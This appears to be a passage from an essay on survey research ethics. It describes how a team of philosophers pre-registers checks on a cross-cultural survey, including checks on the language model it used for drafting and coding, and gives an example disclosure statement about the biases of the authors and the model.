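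The new item still has a standpoint, because it is about a job and a move, which fits some people's lives better than others. What the assistant says first may also matter less than what it says last. But the wording no longer builds in one answer, and people can reject the idea of asking an AI.

Before collecting any answers, the team publishes the checks it will apply:

- **Missing options.** If more than 10 percent of the open answers from a pilot in any country fit none of the options, the team rewrites the options and repeats the pilot there.
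- **Daughter or son.** In each country, 400 people read each version. This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points in the share who put Sari's own wishes first. If the versions differ significantly, the team reports them separately.
- **The model as coder.** Two local readers label 200 open answers in each language. If the model misses more than a fifth of the themes that both of them found, people label all the answers in that language.
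- **Simulated respondents.** The team uses them only to look for confusing wording, and none of their answers enter the results.
- **Dissent.** Any co-analyst can strike out an item or publish a disagreement alongside the findings.

The thresholds are judgement calls, and another team might choose stricter ones. Setting them early matters more than the exact numbers, because it stops the philosophers from dismissing a check as unimportant after they see which result it calls into question.

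When the survey is over, they could write:

> "Three of us are men who teach philosophy in Britain and North America. A language model drafted 40 items for us, and 31 of them concerned one person's rights or choices. Most of the items we drafted ourselves did too. Our co-authors in Yogyakarta, Kano and La Paz wrote 15 of the final 24 items and struck out two that we wanted to keep. The model missed too many themes in Hausa, so people coded those answers. We recruited our co-authors through universities and aid organisations, and all of them speak English. We surveyed adults with a phone in 12 countries, and we expect different answers from people without one. All the drafts are public."

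A critic can use almost every sentence of this. She can compare the 40 drafted items with the final 24, recode the Hausa answers, or ask people in Kano about the two deleted items. She can also object that the philosophers chose who would correct them, and that a midwife who spoke no English would have deleted different items.
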